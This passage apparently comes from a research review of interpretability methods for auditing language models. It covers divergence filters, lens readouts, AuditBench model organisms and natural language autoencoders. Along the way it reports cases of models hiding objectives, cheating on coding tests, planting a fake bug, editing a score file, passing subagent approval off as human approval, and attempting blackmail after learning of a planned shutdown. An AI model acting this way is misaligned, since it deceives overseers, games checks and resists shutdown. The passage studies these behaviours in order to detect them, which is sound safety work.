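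Other late text may justify an answer the model reached by other means. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) trains a probe on the last token before the reasoning, using the difference between the average states for "yes" and "no" answers. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026), which reproduces the effect in an open-weight model, reports that this probe separates the two answers well on most tasks and that pushing the state along the same direction reverses the answer in over half of cases. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) used a similar method on a model's decision whether to call a tool. Their intervention reversed 7 to 79% of decisions, depending on the model and benchmark, and the reasoning that followed often rationalised the new choice. This is better evidence for justification than timing alone, because the researchers changed the early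 state and observed the effect on the later text.

Altering the reasoning text tests whether the model relies on it. Scalena and colleagues altered 20% of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition mathematics. The answer stayed the same in 95% of runs when they altered only the text after the commitment point, and in 61% when they altered the text before it. These results are not fully comparable, because the model still had the intact earlier reasoning in the first case but no unaltered copy of it in the second. When they altered half the numbers after the commitment point, the answer stayed the same in only 72% of runs, so the later text could still affect it.

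Li and colleagues replaced whole steps with text from other responses. Replacing a confabulated step lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points, but replacing a random step lowered it by only 2.1 points. On the symbolic-logic benchmark, replacing a confabulated step lowered accuracy by 8.8 points, so at least there, some steps labeled as confabulated contain text that the model needs.

The model may also need the text to express its answer. If the user asked for a proof, the written proof is the answer, even if the model could correctly answer "true" when forced to before writing any of it. *Drop the Act* therefore treats when an answer is available, whether the written argument supports it, and whether the written steps caused it as separate questions. A proof can be sound even if it contains a long restatement after the answer is available, and stopping at that point doesn't make a proof sound.

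## How can divergence choose positions for a behaviour audit?

A behaviour audit investigates a model for hidden aims, deception or other unwanted conduct. Much of the evidence is in transcripts, and the transcript of a long task can run to tens of thousands of tokens. Methods that describe a hidden state in detail are too slow to use on every token. For example, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model of the same size to describe each hidden state in prose. If each description takes 300 tokens, describing 50,000 positions takes 15 million tokens, while 1,000 positions take 300,000.

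A position filter chooses those 1,000 using a score that takes little compute. A natural candidate is the KL divergence between a middle layer's readout and the final distribution. An auditor can already read the output, so decoding a layer adds little when its readout matches the final distribution. When they differ, the layer may hold information that isn't in the text, but they also differ at a great many ordinary positions.

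### The filter in AuditBench

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, describe a working filter of this kind. They trained 56 model organisms, models with a known hidden behaviour, from Llama 3.3 70B. Each had one of 14 behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. An AI investigator then tried to identify the behaviour with different tools. One tool applied the logit lens at layer 50 of 80 to 50 short prompts, such as "What are you not allowed to say?" It computed the KL divergence between that layer and the final one at each position, and returned only the positions where it was above 12. (The tool gave the investigator little help.)

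A threshold of 12 is very strict. When the final distribution is the first argument of the divergence, a flat readout over Llama's 128,000 tokens diverges from it by at most 11.8 nats. If Sheshadri and colleagues used that order and measured in nats, a position passed only if layer 50 gave the model's likely next tokens less probability than a flat readout would. The filter therefore removes flat readouts and keeps those that strongly favour other tokens. It doesn't show whether that preference comes from the model or the lens. Layer 50 is 63% of the way through the network, a depth at which the plain lens found almost no correct answers in Billa's tests of smaller models.

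Sheshadri and colleagues chose the threshold by trying every whole number from 1 to 15 on a fixed prompt with 12 of the models. At each setting, a language model judged how many of the kept positions gave strong evidence of the hidden behaviour. This measures precision, the share of kept positions that are useful, but not recall, the share of useful positions that the filter keeps.

They say that lower thresholds let in positions where the two predictions are too similar, which they take to mean the model hasn't yet "decided" on its response. A small divergence is more naturally a sign that the readout has already settled. In practice, it still makes sense to exclude these positions, because a readout that nearly repeats the output gives the investigator nothing new.

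The prompts are only a sentence or two long, so it is unclear whether 12 would be a good threshold for a long transcript. The tool also reads only the prompts, not the model's replies. At most of these positions, the final distribution is a prediction of what the user will write next, and there is little reason to expect a chat model to predict that well.

For another tool, Sheshadri and colleagues chose positions by meaning instead. They broke each hidden state into features, had a language model score how well the features at each position fitted a common theme, and dropped the low-scoring positions. This requires a language model call for every position, the kind of computation a divergence filter is meant to avoid.

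### Why names and rare words score high

Suppose the prompt is "The capital of Burkina Faso is". The model's final distribution gives the first piece of "Ouagadougou" a probability of 0.9, while a middle layer gives it 0.00001. That token alone contributes 10.3 nats to the divergence. At another position, where the final distribution gives a comma 0.9 and the middle layer gives it 0.2, the comma contributes only 1.4 nats. The high divergence at the first position isn't suspicious, because the model retrieves the name late and rare tokens start from a very low probability.

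DoLa, a method that Chuang and colleagues introduced in 2023 to make models more factual, relies on the same contrast. They reported that predictions of facts and names kept changing in late layers, while predictions of function words settled early. DoLa tries to use the late changes to improve the answer. At each position, it picks the candidate layer whose readout is farthest from the final distribution, measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence. It then gives each reasonably likely token the score

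ln( p(v) / q(v) )

where p is the final distribution and q is the readout of the chosen layer, and applies softmax to the scores. Tokens whose probability has risen most since that layer gain the most.

In the toy model, the final odds of "Paris" against "Rome" are 6 to 1. Contrasting the final distribution with the middle layer raises them to 21 to 1. But the early layer is farther from the final distribution, so DoLa would choose it if both were candidates. The early layer gives the two cities equal probability, so contrasting with it leaves the odds at 6 to 1.

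Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, found a similar problem when they tested DoLa on ten models from seven families. Among other things, they measured the share of probability on true answers in TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions designed to elicit plausible falsehoods. DoLa raised this share from 0.41 to 0.52 in the original Llama 7B. The DoLa study had reported 0.64 but had left out the softmax. Pythia 6.9B also improved, but most of the other models hardly changed, and the share fell from 0.63 to 0.46 in Qwen 2 72B.

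The patterns across layers also differed between models. In several, the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers both stayed low and then began to rise at the same layer, so there was little in an earlier layer to contrast them with. This doesn't contradict the claim that names settle later than function words, which Da Silva and colleagues didn't test directly. But it is discouraging for an audit, because if true and false answers appear equally late, a high divergence may show where a model is choosing an important word without indicating whether the choice is honest.

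### A filter that corrects for ordinary positions

A filter for long transcripts should therefore compare each position with ordinary positions of the same kind. One useful precedent is *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026), which looks for places where two models disagree and corrects the divergence for their uncertainty. Combined with the AuditBench filter and a few additions, it suggests this procedure:

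| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| Decode a few layers at every position | Documented for one layer by Sheshadri and colleagues |
| Score each position by its divergence from the final distribution | Documented by Sheshadri and colleagues |
| Correct the score for entropy | Documented for two models in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*; a reasonable design for two layers |
| Correct the score for token type | Reasonable design |
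| Compare with matched harmless transcripts | Reasonable design |
| Keep the highest-scoring positions | Documented by Sheshadri and colleagues, with a fixed threshold |
| Inspect them with a closer method | Reasonable design; in AuditBench the investigator saw only the lens readouts |

Neither study tested these steps together, so the accuracy of the complete filter is unknown.

Four layers are enough to show roughly when a prediction changed, and decoding them adds only about 6% to the compute needed to run a 70-billion-parameter model. The rank of the model's eventual token is worth saving as well as its probability. *LLM Microscope* (2025) saves both when it studies whether a model's internals reveal a correct answer.

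For the entropy correction, *Simple LLM Baselines* divides the KL divergence by the sum of the two distributions' entropies:

score = KL / (H₁ + H₂)

This changes the order of positions considerably when a layer's readout replaces the second model. In the first two rows below, the readout spreads probability evenly over 128,000 tokens. In the third, the layer puts 0.99 on one token and 0.01 on another, and the output has these two probabilities reversed.

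| Position | KL (nats) | Sum of entropies | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat readout, certain output | 11.8 | 11.8 | 1.0 |
| Flat readout, output spread over 1,000 tokens | 4.9 | 18.7 | 0.26 |
| Layer and output confident of different tokens | 4.5 | 0.11 | 40 |

The third row has the lowest raw divergence, but it is the only position where the layer clearly favours a different token. The correction moves it to the top. A high corrected score doesn't make a disagreement important, however. The examples in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* include one model using double dollar signs around mathematics where the other used single ones, and one using heading marks where the other used bold text. Models are often very confident about formatting, so a score that is higher for confident disagreements will pick out many formatting differences.

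Token type needs a separate correction because a confidently predicted name still tends to settle later than a confidently predicted comma. One option is to group positions by the type of token the model predicts, then measure how unusual each score is within its group. Suppose names in harmless text have a mean divergence of 9 nats with a standard deviation of 1.5, and commas have a mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5. A comma at 3 nats is four standard deviations above its group's mean and a name at 10.5 is only one above, so the comma ranks first even though the name has the higher raw score. KL values are often skewed, so percentiles may work better than standard deviations when there are enough harmless examples.

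Discarding all punctuation and function words would be simpler but could remove some of the best evidence. In one audit transcript, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a real bug and decided to plant a fake one. Gurnee and colleagues found "panic" in the J-lens readout at the comma where the model switched plans.

The harmless transcripts should come from the same model and resemble the suspect one in task, language, length and chat format. The auditor should compare user messages, tool results and the model's own replies separately, because the model has been trained to write only some of them and because unusually large coordinates can affect one kind of text more than another. If a version of the model from before the suspicious training is available, the auditor can also run it on the same transcript and compare the scores at each position.

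This comparison can hide a behaviour that is always present, such as constant flattery, which is one of the AuditBench behaviours. If the flattering model also produced the supposedly harmless transcripts, its flattery would look normal and the filter would subtract it. Using an earlier version of the model would avoid this problem only if the flattery began in later training.

After these corrections, the auditor keeps the highest-scoring positions and merges neighbouring ones, so that a name split into four tokens doesn't take up four places. The auditor can also mix in some ordinary positions without marking which they are. If the method used to examine the positions more closely finds something sinister at the ordinary ones just as often, its findings at the flagged ones are weak evidence. *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation* (2026) uses a similar control in a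 study of where small disturbances change a model's output. From the first ten tokens of each main output, it picks two positions with a small gap between the top two candidates, one with a median gap and one with a large gap.

### What a flagged position may mean

A high divergence score means only that a middle layer's prediction differs from the model's output, so the next step is to check which tokens ranked highest at each layer.

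If no plausible candidate appears until the last few layers, the prediction settled late. This usually means the word is rare or the lens can't read the middle layers. Late settling alone is weak evidence of hidden behaviour.

A position is more interesting if one answer leads for several layers and another then replaces it. The later layers may have suppressed the first answer, though often for a good reason. In Rana's experiments, the forbidden word rose and then fell when the model *obeyed* the instruction not to use it. If a model is asked whether it edited a test file, a readout that changes from "yes" to "no" deserves a closer look. But the model could be correcting a mistake, or the lens could favour "yes" at that layer whatever the question. Asking a similar question whose true answer is "no" would help to reveal such a bias.

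At other positions, the top words in the middle layers are very unlikely to come next. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a message from a user who had taken 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and wrote that "all my pain is gone". At the word "is", the J-lens showed "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". With a standard dose of 1,000 mg, it showed "safely" and "safe". For the base model, which had not been through chat training, it showed words like "pain" and "feels" at both doses. The chat model seems to have assessed the dose before the user finished the message. A filter for disagreement with the next token could find such positions. But Lincroft and colleagues point out that information the model relies on may never rank first, so lower-ranked tokens are worth checking too.

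In the reverse case, a model settles on an answer early while writing that it is undecided. Next-token divergence can't detect this, so the auditor has to track the token of the eventual answer instead. Open-ended tasks may have no single answer token to track. In the transcript with the planted bug, "fake" filled the J-lens readout throughout the passage where Claude wavered between the fabrication and another honest attempt. The model may have already settled on the fabrication, but it could equally have still been considering it.

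Once two competing tokens are known, an auditor can look at what supports each of them. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Readout Prism*, break each token's row of the unembedding into features that many tokens share:

w_v = μ + Σ z_(v,i) d_i + r_v

Here μ is the average row, d_i is the direction of feature i, z_(v,i) is the amount of that feature in token v, and r_v is whatever the features fail to capture. In the difference between two tokens' logits, μ cancels out. For tokens A and B, feature i contributes

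(z_(A,i) − z_(B,i)) × (d_i · h)

where h is the state the lens passes to the unembedding. If A has 2 units of a feature, B has none and d_i · h is 5, the feature adds 10 to A's lead.

One example is "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a". In Qwen3.5-2B, the logit of "bug" is 20.37 higher than that of "insect". The features contribute 20.43 of this difference and the remainder contributes −0.06. The largest contributions come from features related to software defects. The lens alone would give "bug" a single score without showing which sense of the word produced it.

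The method can't divide up the KL divergence, because softmax and the logarithms make it a nonlinear function of the logits. A practical substitute is to break down the logit difference between the top token at the flagged layer and the top token in the output, at both layers. The features are the same at every layer, so comparing the two breakdowns shows which contributions changed.

These explanations are good but not exact. Across 8,009 logit differences from six models, the features favoured the correct token 92.6% of the time, with a median error of 10.1%. Depending on the model, 19 to 28% of the reconstructions either favoured the wrong token or were off by at least half the true difference. He and colleagues always show the remainder next to the contributions, so an auditor can see when an explanation is unreliable.

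They also found that the text used to fit a lens can change its readouts. In Ministral-3-8B, J-lenses fitted to English and Chinese text disagreed on the top token for every prompt at one layer, while lenses fitted twice in the same language disagreed there on at most 10% of prompts. Yet in up to 78% of prompts, the same feature contributed most to the top tokens of both the English and Chinese lenses. An apparently unrelated word in a flagged readout may therefore be close in meaning to the expected one. A filter that uses a fitted lens has to score the suspect and harmless transcripts with the same lens.

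### How much the filter would miss

Suppose a transcript has 50,000 positions, and 50 of them would help an auditor learn about a hidden behaviour. A filter keeps the 1,000 positions with the highest scores, including 30 of the 50. Its precision is 3%, thirty times the 0.1% expected from random selection. Its recall is 60%, because it misses the other 20.

At a minute each, the 1,000 positions would take a person about 17 hours to inspect, compared with 833 hours for the whole transcript. But 970 of those positions would have nothing relevant, and the person could read meaning into noise at any of them. This is a particular risk with methods that can invent details, as natural language autoencoders sometimes do.

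How much the 20 misses matter depends on where they are. If the 50 relevant positions form five passages of ten tokens, the filter might catch six tokens in each, which would lead the auditor to all five passages. It might also catch every token in three passages and none in the other two. Recall is 60% in both cases, so the number of passages found is a better measure.

Randomly sampling the rejected positions is an inefficient way to find the misses. A sample of 1,000 from the 49,000 rejected positions would contain none of the 20 misses about two times in three. The sample would need about 6,800 positions to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

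Gurnee and colleagues tested another low-compute score against a method that takes more compute, and their result gives some idea of the difficulty. The score measures how strongly the J-lens favours "fictional" and "simulation" over 100 unrelated words, as a sign that Claude suspects it is being tested. It depends on which words appear in the readout rather than on divergence. The test used about 94,000 positions from audits of Claude Opus 4.6, each at the start of one of the model's turns. Natural language autoencoders had flagged 198 of these (0.2%) as showing unspoken awareness of a test.

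Gurnee and colleagues compared the flagged positions with 594 of the others, and the flagged position had the higher score in 85.3% of pairs. This is useful, but if the rate held for all 94,000 positions, the average flagged position would still rank below about 14,000 unflagged ones. The autoencoders can also be wrong, so some of the disagreement may come from their errors.

To test the divergence filter directly, people would need to mark the relevant positions in transcripts from model organisms before seeing any scores. The AuditBench models would be suitable, but Sheshadri and colleagues judged the tool's output without marking positions first. The filter would also have to beat simpler choices, such as the last token of every sentence or the positions where the final distribution has the highest entropy. Another alternative is to let the investigating model choose, as in one of Gurnee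 and colleagues' experiments, where an AI investigator read the transcript and requested J-lens readouts at whatever positions it chose.

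## How well do lens readings find hidden behaviour and errors?

A position filter works only if the readouts at some positions contain words useful to an auditor and high divergence identifies those positions. Researchers have gathered a fair amount of evidence about the first condition but very little about the second.

### A divergence filter in a full audit

AuditBench seems to be the closest existing test of such a filter. Sheshadri and colleagues gave their AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, ordinary chat access to each of the 56 models, either alone or with one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, the investigator had to list ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. They ran every combination of model and tool 16 times.

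The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone. The filtered logit lens gave little benefit on any type of model. In the best tool, a second language model wrote up to 100 varied text openings for the audited model to continue. This raised success to 58.0% without looking inside the audited model.

The tool as a whole did poorly, but this result doesn't show whether the filter was at fault. The problem could also have been the choice of layer, the decision to read only the prompts, or the investigator. When the investigator had a tool for making the model continue raw text, it never used it in two thirds of runs. One model cheats on programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. For that model, a sparse autoencoder, which breaks hidden states into features, showed a feature for the input and output formats of such problems, but the investigator still asked generic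 questions about puzzles and missed the behaviour. Giving the same investigator the same number of readouts from random positions would help to isolate the filter's effect.

The experiment does show that useless readings can do harm. On the models that were hardest to audit, the investigator did worse with nine of the twelve tools than with chat alone. Sheshadri and colleagues think noisy tools lead it to follow false leads, so a filter that passes many harmless positions wastes reading time and may also mislead the investigator.

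### Secrets that fit in one word

The plain lens did better in a study with simpler secrets and no divergence filter. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) describes three kinds of model trained to keep a secret. One gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says it. Another answers as though the user's gender were known, but denies knowing it. The third follows an encoded instruction in its prompt without revealing it. A smaller model, which was told what kind of secret to look for, then had to guess the secret from a single exchange.

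On ordinary questions, adding the lens's top tokens raised the guesser's success in most settings. Readouts from the original model, before it learned the secret, gave no improvement or made the guesses worse, except for the encoded instruction, which the original model could already decode to some extent. This is a good control because it shows that a list of plausible words doesn't help by itself.

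When the question asked for the secret directly, the lens still helped reveal the gender and the instruction, but hardly any method worked for the secret word. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse without retrieving its secret, so the hidden states behind many of these replies contain no trace of it. Writing the beginning of the model's reply for it, for example "My secret is:", needs no access to hidden states and revealed the gender and the instruction more than 90% of the time.

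An earlier study of the same guessing game, *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), found that the secret word often had a high probability at layer 32. Its method averages the readouts over the model's reply, then discards every token the model wrote, so it filters tokens instead of positions. Averaging suits a word that the model represents throughout the reply, but would dilute one that appears only at one comma.

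Much of the difference from AuditBench is probably due to the kind of secret. "Gold" is a token, so it can appear in a readout. But one of the AuditBench behaviours is becoming much more peppy as a conversation goes on, which no token in a readout describes.

### Two models trained to misbehave

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tests the J-lens on two models with more complicated hidden behaviour. Other researchers had trained the first to believe that reward models, the systems that score answers during training, have exploitable biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. The model caters to these biases and conceals that it does so.

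Gurnee and colleagues read the start of replies from a model with a hidden objective. They asked it neutral questions ("What is 17 times 23?"), questions that touch on a bias ("Give me a recipe for banana bread") and questions about itself. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the J-lens's top 25 tokens for all three kinds, but never for a comparison model without the hidden objective. The plain logit lens showed neither word at the same positions. It may therefore miss information that is present in the model, which could explain negative results like the one in AuditBench.

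However, the researchers knew which two words to look for. Most of the other top tokens, such as "ai", "chat" and "assistant", are unremarkable at the start of a chatbot's reply. An auditor who didn't know the objective would have to notice "reward" among them, which would be much easier with the comparison model's readouts alongside.

The second model had learned to cheat on coding tasks. Gurnee and colleagues compared an ordinary version with versions from three stages of its training. The model was first trained on synthetic documents describing ways to cheat. It then learned to cheat through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, and became more broadly misaligned. Finally, it went through safety training, which only partly fixed these problems. Each version got 40 ordinary coding prompts, half of which included a test for the code to pass. The researchers counted how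 often words such as "fake", "trick", "fraud", "secretly" and "hidden" appeared in the J-lens's top ten tokens.

The ordinary version had almost none, while the other three had many, even when the user only wanted a function to check credit-card numbers. The signal was strongest when the researchers forced the reply to begin with "I" and read the lens at that token. It did not appear on prompts unrelated to coding.

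The suspicious words were already common at the first stage, when the model had read documents about cheating but had not yet been through the training that taught it to cheat. They may reflect what it had learned about a kind of deception rather than a disposition to deceive. But the count rose after reinforcement learning and fell after safety training, so reading the documents can't explain all of it.

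Divergence would probably miss the difference between the ordinary and cheating models. If both models' final distributions give the same continuation of "I" a probability of 0.9, and both J-lens readouts give it 0.001, that continuation adds 6.1 nats to KL(final || layer) in each case. The ordinary model's readout contains "code" and "request" while the cheating model's contains "fake" and "secretly", but the score barely depends on which other words receive the probability. A filter for suspicious words would separate the models if the auditor had chosen the right words.

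### Readings from production models

Nobody has planted a behaviour in a commercial model, so nobody knows the right answer in advance. Researchers can still test a reading by changing the model's internal state and watching what the model does. In one of Gurnee and colleagues' scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 has access to a company's email. It learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that day. Before the model wrote anything, the J-lens showed "leverage" and "scandal" at the emails about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" at the shutdown announcement. It also showed "fake" and "fictional".

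Words like "scandal" could simply describe the emails. To test the second group, the researchers removed the J-lens directions for "fake", "fictional" and related words at every position. The model then wrote that the scenario was a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 out of 180 runs, up from none. So something in these directions had been helping the model behave well. These figures compare the modified model with the unmodified one. Removing the same number of unrelated directions would help to rule out general damage to the model as the cause.

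Other cases come from Anthropic's pre-release tests of Claude Opus 4.6. In one, the model edited a score file instead of improving the system, and "manipulation" appeared in the readout as it typed the false values. In another, the model had a subagent approve its action and passed this off as human approval, and "fake" and "fraud" appeared in the readout.

In a third case, a tool returned a wrong value, and the model replaced it with the right one without saying so. The J-lens had shown "hiding" before the tool returned the value. Gurnee and colleagues attribute the word to the system prompt, which had described tool calls as private, but an auditor could have mistaken it for a sign that the model planned to deceive. The researchers chose these transcripts and read them by hand, so the cases don't show how often an auditor would be misled.

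Better evidence comes from a test that applied the J-lens score for suspicion of being tested to whole sets of transcripts. When the researchers rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like real use, the average score fell on all eleven, and clearly on eight. Of sixteen evaluations, twelve scored above Anthropic's internal coding sessions and ten above its internal chat conversations. The score therefore responds to how artificial the prompts look, but it doesn't separate every evaluation from ordinary use.

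### Descriptions in prose

Natural language autoencoders avoid the limit of one token per concept. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build them from two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives a hidden state h in place of one token's embedding and writes a description. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and produces an estimate ĥ of the original state. Training rewards descriptions that make the estimate accurate, which the researchers measure as

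1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average state and E is an average over many states. Always guessing the average state scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The trained autoencoders score between 0.6 and 0.8.

This measure doesn't require a description to be true, or even readable. Both copies first train on summaries written by Claude, so the descriptions start as ordinary prose, and a penalty discourages the verbaliser from drifting away from it. Most of the information seems to lie in the descriptions' ordinary meaning rather than in a private code between the two copies, because paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly.

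The descriptions nonetheless contain many false statements, and further training didn't reduce them. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a specific source that the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes are right more often than details, and that claims repeated at neighbouring positions are more likely to be true. They could establish this only for claims about the text, because there is no comparable way to check claims about what the model intends.

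The most convincing case is one where the researchers later found the cause. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. In one such exchange, the user appeared as a Russian speaker in the descriptions even before the first obvious cue, the word "vodka". The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected faulty training data and found prompts that had been translated into English but paired with replies left in the original language.

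They also ran a full audit of a model whose objective was to exploit reward-model biases. An AI investigator had to discover that the model had learned about these biases as a documented phenomenon. With an autoencoder, the investigator could do this without seeing any training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. When the investigator could search only the pretraining data, which contained the relevant documents, plain search worked well and the autoencoder's descriptions added nothing. The descriptions also did not significantly increase the number of individual biases the investigator found.

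Two features of this test favour the autoencoder. It started as a copy of the misaligned model, so it may have mentioned the biases because its own weights contained them, even if the hidden state did not. Running the same verbaliser on states from an unmodified model would help to test this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also changed an earlier grading rubric to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, then checked the new one against 22 reports that they had graded by hand. The choice of layer also affected the results, as autoencoders trained on states from two thirds of the way through the network often named individual biases but not the reward-model bias that connects them.

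Gurnee and colleagues compared the J-lens with the autoencoder using an AI investigator that chose which positions to read. The investigator judged 18 claims about six transcripts, and another model scored each judgement out of ten. The J-lens did about as well as the autoencoder on four transcripts. On a fifth, where the model gave an even number because its prompt said even numbers earned a reward, the J-lens averaged 4.5 and the autoencoder 10.0. On the Russian transcript, where the J-lens showed nothing specifically Russian before "vodka", the J-lens scored 6.0 and the autoencoder 9.9.

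The correct answers came from the autoencoder study, which gives the autoencoder an advantage, so matching it on four transcripts is a good result for the J-lens. But the comparison doesn't include an investigator that reads only the transcripts. A capable model might guess some of the claims without any internal readings, such as how a model planned the rhyme "rabbit" or whether it noticed a wrong calculation.

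The choice of positions also matters for methods that describe states in prose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described the model's states at 50 random tokens from each reply to look for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected a test. In the blackmail scenario, they found such signs less often than the model wrote its suspicion down. The written remark takes up a small part of a reply of several thousand tokens, and even descriptions of the tokens next to it didn't mention the suspicion. This suggests that filtering positions would be valuable, but that reading a nearby position may not be enough.

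### Predicting wrong answers

Errors are easier to study than hidden aims because researchers can check the answers. *LLM Microscope* tests whether layer-by-layer readouts predict if a model has answered a trivia question correctly. At every layer, it records the readout's entropy and, for the token the model wrote, its rank, whether it is among the most probable tokens, and its negative log probability. When the model is nearly certain of its token, the negative log probability is almost the same as KL(final || layer). A simple classifier uses all four measurements to predict whether the answer is correct.

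| Model | Always guess the commoner outcome | Ask the model how confident it is | Logit lens features | Hidden state at the best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 69.9% | 78.9% | 78.2% | 75.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 59.1% | 59.9% | 77.9% | 67.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 62.1% | 63.4% | 77.6% | 70.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 73.5% | 76.2% | 77.4% | 78.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 56.7% | 72.7% | 75.1% | 78.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 56.5% | 65.2% | 72.9% | 74.9% |

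The lens features contain information about errors, and for the Llama 2 models they are far better than asking the model for its confidence. For Llama 3 8B, asking after the model answers works slightly better than using the lens features. The tuned lens gave almost the same accuracy as the plain one on the three Llama models where the study used it.

These accuracies don't show that the path through the layers matters, because the features include those of the last layer, and a model's uncertainty about its output is already a well-known sign of error. A comparison with a classifier that uses only the final distribution would settle this. The accuracies also don't show how much the divergence-like feature contributes, because the classifier gets all the features at once.

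Lee and Yoshinaga (2026), in *Lightweight Hallucination Detection via Semantic Token-Group Logit Trajectories*, tracked the logits of words such as "True", "Yes", "False" and "No" while models judged 6,084 factual statements. They trained a small network to predict from these logits whether each statement was true, and tested it on subjects not in its training data. Its accuracy ranged from 73.9% to 90.8% across six models, close to that of a similar network that used the full hidden states. For Llama 3.1 8B, it needed only 192 numbers as input.

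Comparing the network with the models' own answers is more useful. Llama 3.1 8B judged 90.0% of the statements correctly, and the network 90.7%. Replacing the model's answers with the network's would therefore correct only slightly more answers than it would spoil. For the much weaker Llama 3.2 1B, the network's accuracy was 73.9%, against 50.8% for the model's own answers, so the model's readouts held information about the statements that its answers didn't reflect.

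Lee and Yoshinaga also found that when a model was wrong, the rejected answer tended to stay closer behind the chosen one, and its rank varied more between statements. Words like "True" usually rose in rank before words like "False", whatever the model eventually answered, so a readout that changes from "yes" to "no" is weak evidence that the model suppressed a confession. The gap between the two answers may be a better sign that something is wrong.

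### Are trained-in behaviours too easy to read?

Much of this evidence comes from model organisms, which may make every method that looks inside a model seem more effective than it is. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) took 33 models, each finetuned on one narrow subject, and ran each one and its predecessor on random web text. They averaged the difference between the two models' hidden states over the first few tokens, then decoded it with the logit lens and Patchscopes. The decoded tokens often named the subject of the finetuning, even though the web text was unrelated to it. For example, the tokens for a model trained on false facts about baking cakes included "Culinary".

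An AI investigator given these results and the output of models steered with the same differences identified the general subject for 91% of the models. The best investigator without this information did so for 39%, even though it could send ten times as many prompts.

Minder and colleagues think these traces are a form of overfitting. If every training text is about cakes, a model can do better in training by representing cakes all the time. Adding one unrelated text for every ten training texts weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of both, the investigators' average grade never exceeded the grade for naming the general subject. Mixing in unrelated texts also made some models learn the false facts less well. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left few traces or none.

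Cywiński and colleagues ran into the same problem with the logit lens itself. In an earlier draft, they trained the secret-word models without unrelated conversations, and methods that read hidden states looked unrealistically good. They later added at least ten times as much unrelated data, and those methods became largely ineffective when the models were asked for the secret word directly.

The AuditBench results partly fit this pattern. Some of its models learned their behaviour from documents about it, and others from example conversations mixed with an equal number of general ones. When models had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing, tools that look inside the model raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the document-trained models and made almost no difference on the others. But the document-trained models were also easier to audit with tools that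 don't look inside, the best of which reached 86.6%. The documents describe the behaviour explicitly, which may matter more than how narrow the training was.

The objection is weaker against the J-lens results. The model that exploits reward-model biases and the model that cheats on code both went through reinforcement learning as well as document training, and the cheating model did its reinforcement learning in Anthropic's production coding environments. The cases from commercial models involve no planted behaviour, but researchers found the fault in the training data in only one of them, the case about replies in Russian.

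AuditBench also contained an unintended fault. A data error had taught some of its models to continue past their own reply and invent the user's next message. Sheshadri and colleagues found this without reading any hidden states, by having a language model search 11,060 investigation transcripts for unplanned behaviour. Real faults arise much more like this one than like the intended ones.

### Behaviour that settles early

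A divergence filter could miss a well-practised bad behaviour. Suppose a model has learned to deny that it edited a test file. At layer 50 its readout gives "No" 0.90 and "Yes" 0.10, and its final distribution gives them 0.95 and 0.05. The divergence is 0.02 nats. The answer is false, but the filter discards the position because the two distributions are so similar.

Switching to the J-lens may not solve this. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at each position across a range of layers. With the widest range, accuracy on questions with several reasoning steps fell to near zero, but the model classified sentiment and answered multiple-choice questions almost as well as before. They infer that automatic processing can bypass the words in the J-lens, and say that practised misbehaviour might too.

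The cheating model provides some evidence both for and against the objection that practice removes the signs of deception. If it did, reinforcement learning should have made the suspicious words rarer, but they became more common. Safety training then reduced them, but the model still misbehaved on coding tasks where it acted as an agent, so a weaker signal did not reliably show that the behaviour had gone. The secret-word models fit the objection better, since they can refuse a direct question without bringing the secret into the states that the lens reads.

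Ordinary conversation can reveal some behaviours that a filter misses, because a behaviour that is practised through constant use also shows up often in the output. In AuditBench, chat alone was enough to identify flattery and self-promotion reliably, even though the models' replies rarely included a confession.

A practised behaviour with a rare trigger is harder to find. One AuditBench behaviour is to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and to treat everyone else normally. The investigator rarely found it through chat, and no tool that reads hidden states helped. On two models with this behaviour, the investigator succeeded in 15 and 14 of 16 runs when it used a tool that had the model write the *user's* messages. The invented users often claimed to work at Anthropic, so the investigator could then test how the model treated people from different companies. A position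 filter can't find the behaviour in a transcript without such a user, because the behaviour never occurs there.
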